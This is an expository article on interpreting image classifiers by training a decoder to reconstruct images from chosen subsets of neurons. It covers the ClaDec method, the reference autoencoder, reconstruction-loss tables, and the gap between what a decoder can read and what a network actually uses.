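# Explaining a chosen set of neurons in a deep network with a learned decoder

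## What it means to explain neurons with a decoder

An artificial neural network computes its output from its input through a long series of simple numerical steps. A training procedure determines these steps by adjusting the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the outputs are right. The trained network can work very well and still be almost impossible to interpret, because a large network produces thousands of intermediate numbers for a single input, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them. One way around this is to choose some of these intermediate numbers and train a second network, called a decoder, to turn them into something familiar that a researcher can study, such as a picture.

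### A clothing classifier

The smallest unit of a network is the *neuron*. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as performing a simple computation on numbers from the neurons before it, for instance a weighted sum followed by a nonlinear function. The resulting number is the neuron's *activation* for that input. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and each layer works on the activations of the previous one.

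A small example uses Fashion-MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. In *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, Schneider and Vlachos (2022) scale these images to 32 by 32 pixels and train a *classifier* on them, a network that assigns each image to a class. An image X enters as 1,024 brightness values and passes through eight convolutional layers, whose neurons respond to small local patterns. The last of these layers outputs 512 activations, and a final layer converts them into ten scores, one for each class. The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer.

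L(X) denotes the 512 activations of that last convolutional layer. A researcher interested in only some of its neurons, perhaps ten, chooses a subset S, and S(X) denotes the shorter list of activations from those neurons.

An *autoencoder* is a pair of networks trained together to reproduce an input image. The encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers, and the *decoder* rebuilds the image from that list. ClaDec, the classifier-decoder method of Schneider and Vlachos, replaces the encoder with an already trained classifier and trains only the decoder. The decoder's output is called the *reconstruction*.

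A reconstruction can only show what a decoder can recover about X from S(X) alone. Schneider and Vlachos also want to know what the activations reveal about the classifier's decision and about the network itself. Most of the method's difficulties arise in drawing these broader conclusions from the reconstruction.

### How to read a reconstruction

Decoders of this kind usually learn by minimising squared pixel error, and Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, spell out what follows from that choice. In the notation used here, the best possible decoder D for a list of activations s is

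D(s) = E[X | S(X) = s],

the average of all the images that would have produced s, with common images weighing more than rare ones.

One pixel is enough to see why. Suppose that ten chosen neurons respond identically to two equally common kinds of handbag, one with brightness 0 at a certain pixel and the other with brightness 200. A decoder that outputs 0 is right half the time and has an average squared error of 20,000, and so does a decoder that outputs 200. An output of 100 is never right, yet its average squared error is 10,000, and no other value does better. So the decoder paints the pixel grey. Sharp areas in a reconstruction are the ones that the activations pin down, while blur marks what they leave open. (A real decoder only approximates the ideal average, and a weak one adds blur of its own, which is why ClaDec compares its reconstructions with those of an ordinary autoencoder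 of the same architecture.)

A second complication is that the decoder also learns what realistic images look like, because the average runs over realistic images. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders on hand-designed image features computed from greyscale photographs, so the features contained no colour. The decoders still produced colour pictures, and often got the sky, sea, grass and trees right. Elsewhere they left areas grey, and occasionally they chose a wrong colour. This learned expectation about typical images is the decoder's *generative prior*, and it operates whatever activations the decoder receives. Even a correct detail in a reconstruction may therefore have come from the prior rather than the neurons.

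Two standards apply to the result. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects the neurons or network it explains; Schneider and Vlachos call it fidelity. *Comprehensibility* is how easily a person can understand the explanation. An explanation can easily have one without the other. One that reproduced the original photograph would be perfectly comprehensible but worthless, because it would look the same whatever the classifier did. At the opposite extreme, Schneider and Vlachos trained a decoder only to produce images that the classifier would label correctly, and no person could recognise the images.

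### Carried information and used information

*Carried information* is whatever a decoder can recover about the input from the chosen neurons. *Used information* is the part of it that changes what the network does next. A reconstruction is evidence about carried information. Schneider and Vlachos expect it to be evidence about used information too, because a classifier should encode what matters for the class and drop the rest. When their decoder's reconstructions of handbag images lost grey tones that an ordinary autoencoder preserved, they concluded that the classifier does not rely on exact grey tones.

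Inferring from a detail's absence is safer than inferring from its presence. In a plain feed-forward network, a detail missing from an entire layer cannot affect the answer, because the later layers receive information only through that layer. The decoder's failure to find a detail does not quite prove that it is missing, however. The inference fails if the decoder uses only a subset of the layer, because neurons outside the subset may carry the same detail.

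Inferring that a network uses information because its neurons contain it is much weaker, and some of the evidence against this inference comes from ClaDec's own experiments. Schneider and Vlachos trained decoders on a ten-class classifier at several stages of its training. With random weights, the classifier had 10% accuracy, which is chance, and the decoder's reconstruction loss was 5.4. After 64 passes through the data, the classifier reached 90% accuracy and the loss rose to 6.1, so the decoder recovered more of the image from the untrained network. That network therefore carried a great deal of information that contributed nothing to correct classification. Schneider and Vlachos explain the better reconstruction by a known property of random projections, which roughly preserve the distances between data points, while training loses some of this distance information in order to separate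 the classes.

The image classifier AlexNet is a similar case. Dosovitskiy and Brox decoded its 1,000 output scores, one for each class, and could still recover the colours and rough positions of objects. When they set the five highest scores to zero and decoded the rest, the quality of the reconstruction hardly changed. Most of the information about the image was in the small scores of classes that AlexNet had not predicted, even though the highest score alone determines its answer.

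A researcher has to interfere with a network to find out whether it uses a piece of information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and keeps a separate list of activations for each. They trained it to count black shapes, from one to ten. At each layer, they ran two tests on the patches that contained a shape. In one, they tested whether a simple linear decoder could read the total count from a patch's activations. In the other, called activation patching, they copied those activations from the network's run on one image into its run on another and checked whether the prediction changed.

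The two tests gave conflicting results. In the final layers, the linear decoder recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but swapping the activations did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, the decoder recovered little, but copying activations from a two-object image into the run of a one-object image changed the answer from one to two, even though the patch showed the same object in both images. The pattern held over 20 pairs of images. The experiment used one model on an artificial task, so it shows that such mismatches occur but not how often.

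*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that small transformers trained on nested brackets show a similar split between what a decoder can read and what the network uses. A decoder could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but deleting the directions it read this from had almost no effect on the task. However, performance collapsed when a single connection carrying information about which bracket was currently open was blocked. These models had only two layers, and nobody has tested whether the split is as clear in large ones.

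Neuroscientists met this problem earlier. According to *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), successful decoding from a brain region shows that the information is present there, but saying that the region *represents* it also implies that other regions read it out. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to artificial networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They recommend removing or altering the information and checking whether the later computation changes as predicted.

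Whether information counts as "carried" also depends on the decoder. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of the concept of representation, notes that a decoder tests whether information is available to a decoder of that kind. A linear decoder may miss what a deeper one would find, which could partly explain why Huang and Chang recovered so little from their middle layers. The opposite error is also possible, since ClaDec's decoders have several nonlinear layers and may extract details that the classifier's own next layer, with its much simpler operations, never could.

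### Why decode part of a layer

A reconstruction from all 512 activations shows everything the layer carries at once. A bag's shape, shade and resemblance to other bags appear in a single picture, so a viewer cannot tell which neurons supplied which. Decoding one neuron at a time is of limited help because a single neuron rarely holds a whole concept. Schneider and Vlachos cite earlier work by Fong and Vedaldi for the view that groups of neurons often encode a concept jointly. They add that activations tend to correlate, so the same pattern may be partly recoverable from many different neurons.

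Hu and colleagues give an example from the prefrontal cortex, where researchers could still decode what task an animal was performing after excluding every neuron that individually responded to the task. Someone examining the remaining neurons one by one would have missed this information. Hu and colleagues also point to image networks in which single units had a recognisable meaning and altering them changed the network's behaviour, so the single neuron is sometimes the right thing to explain. They recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Subsets suit this approach because a researcher can enlarge or shrink S and see at what size a recognisable concept appears. However, someone has to choose S, since the layer does not come with labelled groups.

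### How it differs from saliency maps and activation maximization

Two better-known methods serve different purposes. A *saliency map* shows which pixels of an image mattered for an output. In the simplest version that Montavon and colleagues describe, the score of pixel i is the squared derivative of the output f with respect to that pixel, (∂f/∂xᵢ)², and a heatmap displays the scores. For a photograph of a handbag, the map might highlight the handle, but it wouldn't show which properties of the handle the network detected. In an example from Schneider and Vlachos, a heatmap highlights a girl's face, but the classifier may be relying on skin colour or on features such as the nose and eyes, and the map looks the same in both cases.

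*Activation maximization* searches for the input that excites a neuron most, usually with a penalty that keeps the result fairly close to ordinary images. The result is a kind of ideal stimulus for the neuron and isn't based on any particular photograph. A decoder starts from a particular photograph, here the handbag, and shows how much of it the chosen neurons encode.

Hu and colleagues warn that both saliency maps and pictures of what excites a neuron can show compelling structure but be only weakly related to the computation they are supposed to explain. The same risk applies to a decoder with a strong generative prior. Schneider and Vlachos regard saliency and reconstruction as complementary and recommend using them together.

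### From inverted images to chosen neurons

The idea of running a network backwards is old. A textbook by Christopher Bishop from 1995 already contained the proposal to train a second network as the inverse of the first, with the difficulty that many inputs can lead to the same output and a unique inverse usually does not exist. The modern work begins with Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, which appeared at a computer vision conference in 2015. They trained no decoder. Starting from random noise, they adjusted an image x step by step to minimise

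‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x),

where Φ(x) is the network's representation of x, Φ₀ is the representation to invert, and R is a penalty on images that look unnatural. They separated their question, *what* information an output preserves, from the question of *how* the network arrives at it. They also reconstructed images from selected groups of neurons, years before ClaDec.

Later in 2015, Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced the search with a trained decoder, which cut the time per image from about six seconds to about five milliseconds once trained. From AlexNet's highest layers, Mahendran and Vedaldi had obtained fairly sharp pictures that lost the original colours and positions, while the decoder produced blurry pictures with the colours and positions roughly right. The results differ because the search looks for any natural-looking image that matches the activations, whereas the decoder produces the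 image closest on average to the original. Someone who saw only the pictures from the search would wrongly conclude that the upper layers discard colour.

Schneider and Vlachos (2020) adopted the trained decoder for ClaDec in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, which they presented at a data analysis symposium in 2021. That version decoded only whole layers, and its closing paragraph lists subsets of layer activations as future work. The longer journal version decoded such subsets, down to individual neurons, and added a study with human participants. Language-model decoders, which describe activations in sentences, came later.

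## Training the decoder and a reference to compare it with

Training and using a ClaDec decoder takes four steps:

1. Freeze the classifier, so that its weights keep the values they had at the end of training.
2. Choose the neurons S, run a large set of images through the classifier and record the activations S(X) for each image X.
3. Train a decoder D to turn S(X) back into X. The training procedure adjusts only the decoder's weights, in order to reduce the squared error summed over all pixels, Σᵢ (Xᵢ − D(S(X))ᵢ)².
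4. To explain a new image, run it through the classifier as far as S and feed the activations to the decoder.

Explaining a new image takes one pass through each network. The full method can add a second loss term, weighted by α, that rewards correct classification of the decoder's output, but here α is zero. The classifier's weights stay frozen during training. Otherwise, the classifier would gradually turn into an ordinary encoder, and the pictures would no longer explain the original network.

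The decoder needs no labels, because the original image is the target, but it does need enough images similar to the classifier's training data. With too few, the reconstructions are poor regardless of the classifier. Schneider and Vlachos suggest enlarging a small collection with altered copies of its images, or starting from an autoencoder already trained on other data. They estimate that an explanation takes roughly as much computation as training the model. Grad-CAM, a popular saliency method, needs no preparation, while LIME, which fits many small approximate models, can take much more computation. Each choice of S needs its own decoder, so ClaDec's computation also grows with the number of subsets. Splitting a layer of 512 neurons into groups of ten would require about 51 decoders.

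### Networks and data

Schneider and Vlachos tested two kinds of classifier, VGG-11 and ResNet-10. The clothing classifier described earlier is a VGG-11, a plain stack of layers. ResNet-10 consists of blocks, with extra connections that add each block's input to its output. The decoder for the VGG network roughly reverses the classifier. It has one fully connected layer and then five deconvolutional layers, which spread each number over a small patch of a larger grid. Each deconvolutional layer doubles the grid's width and height, so the five together expand it from 1 by 1 to 32 by 32. The activations of earlier layers already form a larger grid, so Schneider and Vlachos removed some of the deconvolutional layers when decoding them to keep the output the right size. Different layers therefore have different decoders, which makes the layers harder to compare.

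Schneider and Vlachos used Fashion-MNIST, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and CIFAR-100, which contains small colour photographs in 100 classes. They set aside 10,000 images for testing. They trained the classifiers and decoders for 64 epochs (passes through the training data) and repeated everything five times. The classifiers reached over 99% accuracy on MNIST and over 92% on Fashion-MNIST, but only a little over 45% on CIFAR-100.

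### Why squared error produces averages

A few lines of algebra show why the best possible decoder outputs an average. Fix a list of activations s and a pixel i, and let a be the brightness that the decoder outputs there. Let m be the average brightness of that pixel over all images with activations s. The error for any one of these images is

Xᵢ − a = (Xᵢ − m) + (m − a).

Squaring this gives (Xᵢ − m)², (m − a)² and a cross term, 2(m − a)(Xᵢ − m). Averaged over the images, the cross term vanishes, because deviations from a mean average out to zero. What remains is

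E[(Xᵢ − a)² | s] = Var(Xᵢ | s) + (m − a)².

The decoder cannot change the variance, so it minimizes the loss by outputting a = m, which makes (m − a)² zero. The loss is a sum over pixels, so this holds for each pixel separately. No term in the loss favors combinations of pixels that look like a real object, so the best output may be an average of many handbags that doesn't look like any handbag.

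Suppose that the chosen neurons leave two possibilities open for a certain image. Among the training images with these activations, 70% are sneakers and 30% are trousers. The ideal output is then

D(s) = 0.7 · (average of those sneakers) + 0.3 · (average of those trousers).

If the background is black (brightness 0) and the garments have brightness 200, a pixel that only the trousers cover comes out at 0.3 × 200 = 60, one that only the sneaker covers at 140, and one that both cover at 200. The result is a fairly clear sneaker with a faint pair of trousers over it. Schneider and Vlachos saw overlays of these same two classes when they decoded ten neurons. At a pixel that only one garment covers, the average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 × 200² = 8,400, and no decoder can reduce it, because the activations don't determine which garment it is.

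The weights in this mixture also depend on the images used to train the decoder. If the same collection held twice as many trousers, the odds would change from 7:3 to 7:6 and the ghost would brighten from 60 to about 92, even though the classifier and its activations would be the same. This is one reason to train the decoder on data that resemble the classifier's own.

If the activations determine the image completely, the ideal decoder returns that image, but if they contain no information about it, the ideal decoder always returns the average image of the whole collection. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (Schneider and Prabhushankar, 2023) uses this kind of constant output in its mathematical model of a classifier whose outputs are still identical for all inputs. *The learning phases in NN* (Schneider, 2022) shows for a simple linear case that when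 the noise in a network's output is large, the decoder also does better to ignore the output and return the mean.

### Two causes of blur

Averaging the equation above over all activations and adding up the pixels gives the loss of any decoder D, ideal or not:

E‖X − D(S(X))‖² = E[Var(X | S(X))] + E‖E[X | S(X)] − D(S(X))‖².

The variance term is *missing information*, the detail that the activations do not determine. The other term is *decoder error*, the distance between D's output and an ideal decoder's. Both can blur a reconstruction, and someone who sees only the reconstruction cannot tell them apart. A person unfamiliar with decoders would probably attribute all the blur to the classifier.

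To separate the two, Schneider and Vlachos use the ordinary autoencoder mentioned earlier, the *reference autoencoder*. Its encoder has the same architecture as the classifier up to the decoded layer, and its decoder has the same architecture as ClaDec's. The only difference is that its encoder and decoder are trained together, solely to reproduce the input, so the encoder can store whatever the decoder needs. If a detail is missing from the reference's reconstruction, the cause is probably the size of the code, the architecture, the training time or the data. Schneider and Vlachos therefore attribute a distortion to the classifier only if it appears in ClaDec's reconstruction and not in the reference's.

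The gap between the two losses usually overstates how much the classifier discarded. In the reference, the encoder adapts to the decoder during training and learns a code that the decoder handles well. The classifier's activations don't adapt to ClaDec's decoder, so they may contain a detail in a form that the decoder fails to extract in 64 epochs. The detail will then appear in the reference but not in ClaDec's picture, just as if the classifier had discarded it.

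### Reading the three images

An explanation shows the original image, ClaDec's reconstruction and the reference's reconstruction side by side. In the handbag pictures, both reconstructions lack fine texture, so its absence from ClaDec's is not evidence about the classifier. The classifier may well ignore texture, but this decoder would have lost it anyway. The missing grey tones mentioned earlier are evidence, because the reference's reconstruction keeps them.

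Some details change instead of disappearing. When Schneider and Vlachos decoded the final layer of the ResNet classifier for a CIFAR-100 photograph of a palm tree on a sandy beach, the sky stayed blue but the sand turned into greenery. The reference stayed fairly close to the original. They take this as a hint that sand and sea did not push the classifier towards a beach scene. The greenery may come from the decoder's generative prior, since the class scores do not determine what the ground looks like. If so, only the loss of the sand is evidence about the classifier.

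Comparing several layers can show roughly where a change happens. For example, the ResNet digit classifier mistook a handwritten 9 for a 7. In the picture decoded from the third-last layer, the digit still looks more like a 9, although its loop isn't quite closed. The opening is wider one layer later, and the final layer's picture shows a 7. That final picture is the weakest evidence of the three, because the reference also visibly distorts this 9, and no other digit, at the final layer, but not at the two earlier ones.

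If the reference is practically identical to the original, as it is for most digits, comparing ClaDec's picture with the original is enough. If the reference is poor, only coarse differences are meaningful. On CIFAR-100, for example, Schneider and Vlachos could rely on large changes of shape and colour but not on fine detail. If ClaDec's picture and the reference look the same, either the classifier has learned features much like those of an autoencoder, or the method is of little use for that layer.

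Schneider and Vlachos also show maps of the difference between the two reconstructions, with red where the reference is brighter and green where ClaDec's is. These maps look like saliency maps but do not show importance. If a classifier ignores grey tones, ClaDec may reconstruct both dark and light areas as grey, so the same cause can produce both colours.

Decoding the same CIFAR-100 photographs with both VGG and ResNet gives some support for the comparison. The reference reconstructions were similar for the two architectures, while ClaDec's differed in the ground under the palm tree, the shape of its crown and the colours of a lion. We would expect this if only ClaDec's reconstructions depend on the particular classifier, but the evidence is a visual comparison of a few images.

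### A linear example

Even with a perfect decoder, a classifier's reconstructions should be worse than the reference's. Schneider and Vlachos explain why with a model simple enough to solve exactly. The encoder and decoder are both linear, and the encoder produces a single number y.

For example, suppose each input consists of two uncorrelated numbers with mean zero, x₁ with variance 9 and x₂ with variance 1. The reference can use any y. The best choice is the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most, which here is x₁. The reference's decoder then returns (x₁, 0), and the average squared error is 1, the variance of x₂.

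Now suppose the model to be explained is a regression whose target depends only on x₂, so that y = x₂, the second principal component. Given only y, the best ClaDec's decoder can do is return (0, x₂), with an average squared error of 9. This total loss is nine times the reference's, even though the decoder perfectly reconstructs x₂, the only value that matters for the model's task.

The example also suggests a use for the reference besides finding losses. ClaDec's reconstruction includes x₂, but the reference's does not. An encoder trained only to preserve as much variance as possible would have dropped x₂, so the model probably kept it because of its task. Details that ClaDec reproduces *better* than the reference therefore deserve particular attention.

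Most models lie between these cases. If y = x₁/3 + x₂, the best decoder recovers half the variance of each number, and the error is 4.5 + 0.5 = 5. The model gives x₂ three times the weight of x₁, but x₁ still dominates the reconstruction because it varies much more. So a feature can stand out in a reconstructed picture even if the model gives it little weight.

### Reconstruction losses from layer to layer

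Schneider and Vlachos measured both losses at five depths, counting layers backwards from the output. Layer −1 holds the class scores, ten for clothing and 100 for CIFAR-100. In the VGG network, layer −2 is the last convolutional layer, with 512 activations. Each cell gives ClaDec's loss and then the reference's.

| Layer | VGG, Fashion-MNIST | VGG, CIFAR-100 | ResNet, Fashion-MNIST | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
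|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.240 / 0.038 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.144 / 0.029 | 0.185 / 0.071 |
| −2 | 0.109 / 0.017 | 0.11 / 0.06 | 0.022 / 0.0006 | 0.057 / 0.002 |
| −3 | 0.062 / 0.013 | 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.007 / 0.0004 | 0.014 / 0.001 |
| −4 | 0.042 / 0.003 | 0.10 / 0.02 | 0.017 / 0.0006 | 0.015 / 0.002 |
| −5 | 0.038 / 0.002 | 0.08 / 0.01 | 0.002 / 0.0015 | 0.003 / 0.005 |

ClaDec's loss is higher than the reference's in all but one cell, and it generally grows towards the output. For the VGG clothing classifier, it more than doubles in the last step, from 512 activations to ten scores. The reference reaches 0.038 on the same data with a code of only ten numbers. ClaDec matches that only at layer −5, which, going by the published filter counts, has 4,096 activations, four times the number of pixels in the image. The loss evidently depends much more on what a code is trained for than on its length.

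ResNet's losses are mostly much lower. Schneider and Vlachos attribute this to the connections that carry information past each block and to gentler shrinking, since this network still has a 4 by 4 grid just before its final layer. They also observe that the gap between ClaDec and the reference widens towards the output. This is true for clothing but not for VGG on CIFAR-100, where the gap falls from 0.09 at layer −4 to 0.04 at layer −1. The reference's loss rises from 0.02 to 0.12 between those layers, so a small gap near the output does not mean the classifier kept almost all the information.

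The table can also be used to check the decoders. Each layer or block works only on the output of the one before it, so it cannot contain information about the image that the previous one lacked. With ideal decoders, the loss could therefore stay level or rise towards the output, but never fall. For ResNet on clothing, it falls from 0.017 at layer −4 to 0.007 at layer −3. The information needed for a loss of 0.007 must already have been present at layer −4, so at least 0.010 of the loss there is decoder error. The reference loss at layer −4 is only 0.0006, so comparing against it does not reveal this error. The usual rule would attribute the whole gap between the two losses to the classifier, when more than half of it came from the decoder. VGG on CIFAR-100 has a smaller problem of the same kind between layers −3 and −2.

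The exceptional cell, ResNet on CIFAR-100 at layer −5, is due to imperfect training of the reference. Its encoder has the same architecture as the classifier, so with the classifier's weights it could have matched ClaDec's loss of 0.003, but training ended at 0.005. Because the reference is itself a trained network, its loss is only an estimate of the lowest achievable loss.

### Decoding an untrained network

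A classifier with random weights has learned nothing, so it is a useful test of what a low loss means. Schneider and Vlachos obtained a lower loss from such a network than from the finished classifier, but the loss did not rise steadily during training. ClaDec's loss was 5.4 with random weights, rose to 6.4 after one epoch and 6.6 after four, then fell to 6.2 after 16 and 6.1 after 64. Each change was statistically significant. These losses are on a different scale from those in the table above and can't be compared with them. The reference loss stayed at about 3.3 throughout because it does not depend on the classifier.

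The random network was still a poor encoder compared with the reference. Its pictures were about as sharp, but several had altered shapes or details. Its reconstruction loss was lower than the trained classifier's, yet the trained network's pictures were more useful for classification. A new classifier reached 89.5% accuracy when trained on them, against 85% when trained on the random network's pictures. A low loss is therefore not a reliable sign that a network has understood its images. Neither is a high loss, since the loss fell between epochs 4 and 64 while accuracy rose slightly, from 88.5% to 90.4%.

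Schneider and Prabhushankar propose one way that learning to classify can destroy information. In their simplified data, some images of a class show its features strongly and others show them weakly. Say the strengths are 3 and 1. Early in training, the network's probability for the correct class rises quickly for the strong images and slowly for the weak ones, so a decoder can use the output to tell them apart. Later, both probabilities approach 1 and the outputs become almost identical. The best reconstruction for either kind of image is then the midpoint, 2, which is wrong for both. This loss doesn't affect classification, since both kinds of image belong to the same class. The proof covers only single-layer networks.

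Their experiments with VGG, ResNet and a linear classifier showed a matching pattern, in which the loss stayed nearly constant at first, then fell, then rose, most clearly in the layers nearest the output. Schneider's pictures from the linear classifier illustrate this. The reconstructions after eight epochs were better than those from the untrained model, which were blurrier. They were also better than those after 256 epochs, which often showed jackets in the wrong grey tone and lacked the front of a shoe's sole.

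In the ClaDec experiment, by contrast, the loss rose first and fell later. Timing could explain part of the disagreement. Schneider and Prabhushankar measured after 1, 2, 4 and 8 batches of 128 images, and so on, while the ClaDec experiment has no measurement between the random network and a complete epoch, which is about 470 such batches. It also began with a learning rate 50 times as high, so the loss could have dipped and risen again before the epoch ended. Timing does not explain why the loss moved in opposite directions late in training. Schneider and Prabhushankar kept the learning rate constant, while the ClaDec experiment reduced it twice, but nobody has tested whether that is the reason. In both sets of experiments, the network with the lowest loss was not the most accurate classifier.

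Reconstruction loss is a reasonable guide to how much general information a layer retains, including information that is useless for the network's own task. Schneider and Prabhushankar froze classifiers at different stages of training and fitted a simple linear classifier to their activations for a new task, such as finding the strongest colour in an image. Accuracy on the new task tended to peak at about the stage where reconstruction loss was lowest, well before the original classifier performed best. When a researcher wants to know what training added to a layer, the untrained copy of the classifier is worth decoding as a second reference, because a detail that also comes through with random weights has little to do with what the classifier learned.

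### A fair reference for a few neurons

For a whole layer, the reference's code is as long as the list of activations it is compared with. For a chosen set of k neurons, the code must be set to k units to keep the comparison fair. Ten numbers usually preserve less of an image than 512, so a reconstruction from ten of a layer's 512 neurons will look poor beside one from a 512-unit code, even if the ten neurons are very informative.

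In the linear example, the explained model had one unit and a loss of 9. A reference with two units would reproduce both numbers perfectly and have a loss of 0, so the full loss of 9 would seem to result from what the model encodes. The fair reference has one unit and a loss of 1. No single linear unit can have a lower loss, so only the other 8 result from what the model encodes.

(In theory, the length of the code need not matter. Schneider and Vlachos note that a single real number has room for an unlimited amount of information, if a nonlinear encoder and decoder could exploit it without error. Trained networks come nowhere near this, so in practice the number of units limits what they preserve.)

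In their subset experiments, Schneider and Vlachos compare the pictures from small groups of neurons with pictures from the whole layer, but do not describe a reference of this kind. Their comparison shows that fewer neurons give blurrier pictures, but not how much of that blur would occur with any code of the same size. A reference would be straightforward to build by narrowing the last layer of the reference encoder to k units and training it with the decoder as before. The same reference works for every subset of that size, so 51 groups of ten neurons would need 51 decoders but only one additional autoencoder.

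Ten neurons from a classifier will almost always do worse than such a reference, because its k units learn to encode the whole image together, while the ten neurons belong to a layer in which 502 others encode the rest of the information. The reference is mainly useful for showing what a decoder can recover from ten numbers at best, so that viewers know how much detail to expect before concluding that the neurons lack it.

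## What part of a layer reveals

Schneider and Vlachos ran their subset experiments on the last convolutional layer of the VGG clothing classifier, which has 512 activations. They chose consecutively numbered neurons for each subset, which is as good as choosing at random because a neuron's number is unrelated to what it responds to. Neurons in upper layers often respond strongly to only one class or a few, so Schneider and Vlachos expected a small group to describe some classes well and others badly.

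### Shrinking the group

In one experiment, each subset of neurons contained all the smaller ones. The reconstructions lost detail steadily as the subset shrank, and a viewer could only guess the class from a single neuron.

Some loss of detail was inevitable. A decoder that receives extra neurons can ignore them, so with ideal decoders the reconstruction loss never rises when S grows. Schneider and Vlachos publish their subset results only as pictures, without a table of losses or accuracies, so readers have to judge by eye how quickly the loss falls. The pictures also don't show how much the result depends on which neurons were chosen.

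One neuron reveals little because its decoder receives a single number, so any two images that produce the same number get the same reconstruction. The neurons in this layer also output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. If a neuron outputs zero for every image in seven of the ten classes, its decoder produces the same picture for all of them, an average of seven kinds of clothing.

### Ten neurons at a time

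The other experiment used subsets with no neurons in common, each containing about 2% of the layer, or roughly ten neurons. For every subset, the decoder turned images from some classes into recognisable prototypes, though with much less detail than a decoder for the whole layer. Images from other classes came out as faint, blurry overlays of several garments, as the sneakers and trousers described earlier did when decoded from neurons 10 to 20. Schneider and Vlachos conclude that the subset contains no neuron closely tied to those classes, so the decoder cannot tell them apart.

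A decoder given only the name of a class could still produce a clear prototype for most clothing, because its best output would be the average picture of that class, which is still a recognisable garment. A clear picture of a dress therefore shows only that the ten neurons encode the class. To show that they carry more information, the picture would have to match the particular dress in the input in some detail, such as sleeve length.

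The picture also doesn't show how the information is spread within the group. As Schneider and Vlachos point out, the decoder may reconstruct a class well because most neurons contribute a little or because a few are strongly tied to that class. Decoding smaller parts of the group could distinguish the two cases.

### Earlier experiments with parts of a network

In 2014, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted parts of a network closely modelled on AlexNet. Its first two convolutional stages are split into two streams that exchange no information. Inverting each stream on its own gave mainly coarse areas of colour for one and mainly fine variations in brightness for the other, although nothing in the training procedure directly encouraged this difference. The architecture supplied the two subsets of neurons in this case, but a plain VGG layer has no such built-in division.

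They also selected neurons by position, taking the central 5 by 5 patch of each layer. In some layers, they recovered a much smaller part of the image than could in theory influence those neurons. By the fifth convolutional layer, the entire image could in theory influence them.

Mahendran and Vedaldi's search penalises unnecessary variation, so it tends to leave a region of the picture flat if the chosen neurons do not respond to it. ClaDec's decoder would instead fill that region with an average of plausible images.

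In 2015, Dosovitskiy and Brox took a photograph of a red apple, made a green and a blue version by changing its hue, and decoded AlexNet's 1,000 class scores for all three. They decoded the complete list of scores, the list with only the five highest kept, and the list with those five set to zero. Removing the top five made little difference to the decoded images, whereas keeping only the top five damaged them much more.

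Dosovitskiy and Brox used the same decoder throughout this comparison, trained on complete lists of scores. A list with 995 zeros is unlike anything in its training data, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from missing information. The same problem affects their pictures from single neurons, for which they activated one neuron and set the rest of its layer to zero. For neurons that represent classes, the picture looked rather like the average of all images in the class and was recognisable for only some classes. ClaDec avoids this problem by training a new decoder for each subset, so a poor picture from ten neurons cannot be the result of setting the other 502 to zero.

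Shu's (2026) preprint, *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, reports much richer pictures from small parts of a layer. It inverts one channel at a time, a channel being the set of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in the image. The method sends the channel's activations backwards through the frozen classifier, using the classifier's derivatives at that particular photograph, and learns only how to rescale the signal along the way. In four networks, pictures from single channels in deep layers still showed the layout of the whole scene. This doesn't contradict ClaDec's single-neuron results, because a channel usually contains many neurons. The derivatives also depend on the photograph, so they can add information that the channel's activations lack, whereas ClaDec's decoder receives only S(X).

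### Why random neurons do nearly as well as the whole layer

Ten neurons out of 512 can give a recognisable garment because the neurons in a wide layer encode much of the same information. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, measured this overlap in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained one linear classifier for a new task on a random subset of the neurons in the second-last layer and another on the full layer, then compared their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, the classifier using a random 20% of the 2,048 neurons in that layer of ResNet50 came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy.

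Nanda and colleagues call this *diffused redundancy*. It is diffused because almost any random subset works once it is large enough. They measure it as

DR = 1 − k/n,

where n is the number of neurons in the layer and k is the smallest subset size at which random subsets reach, on average, a chosen fraction of the full layer's accuracy. The table converts their results for a fraction of 90% into the share of neurons that must be kept.

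| Network | Neurons in layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 20% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 10% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |

The number of neurons needed depends on the task and the width of the layer. For ResNet50, about 200 neurons are enough for CIFAR-10, but telling apart 102 kinds of flower takes about 1,600. When Nanda and colleagues retrained ResNet50 with only eight neurons in its second-to-last layer, they needed about 90% of them to match the full layer.

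Part of the explanation is that large random subsets are much alike. From about 20% of the layer upwards, k random neurons also served about as well as the k directions in which the layer's activations vary most. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) proposes that each large chunk of a layer contains the information of the whole layer plus some independent noise. Its experiments set all but a random chunk of a wide final layer to zero, with 500 random chunks of each size. Above a certain size, a chunk behaved much like a complete network of that width, and its test error fell in proportion to the inverse square root of its size. This fits the proposal, because averaging independent measurements reduces noise at the same rate.

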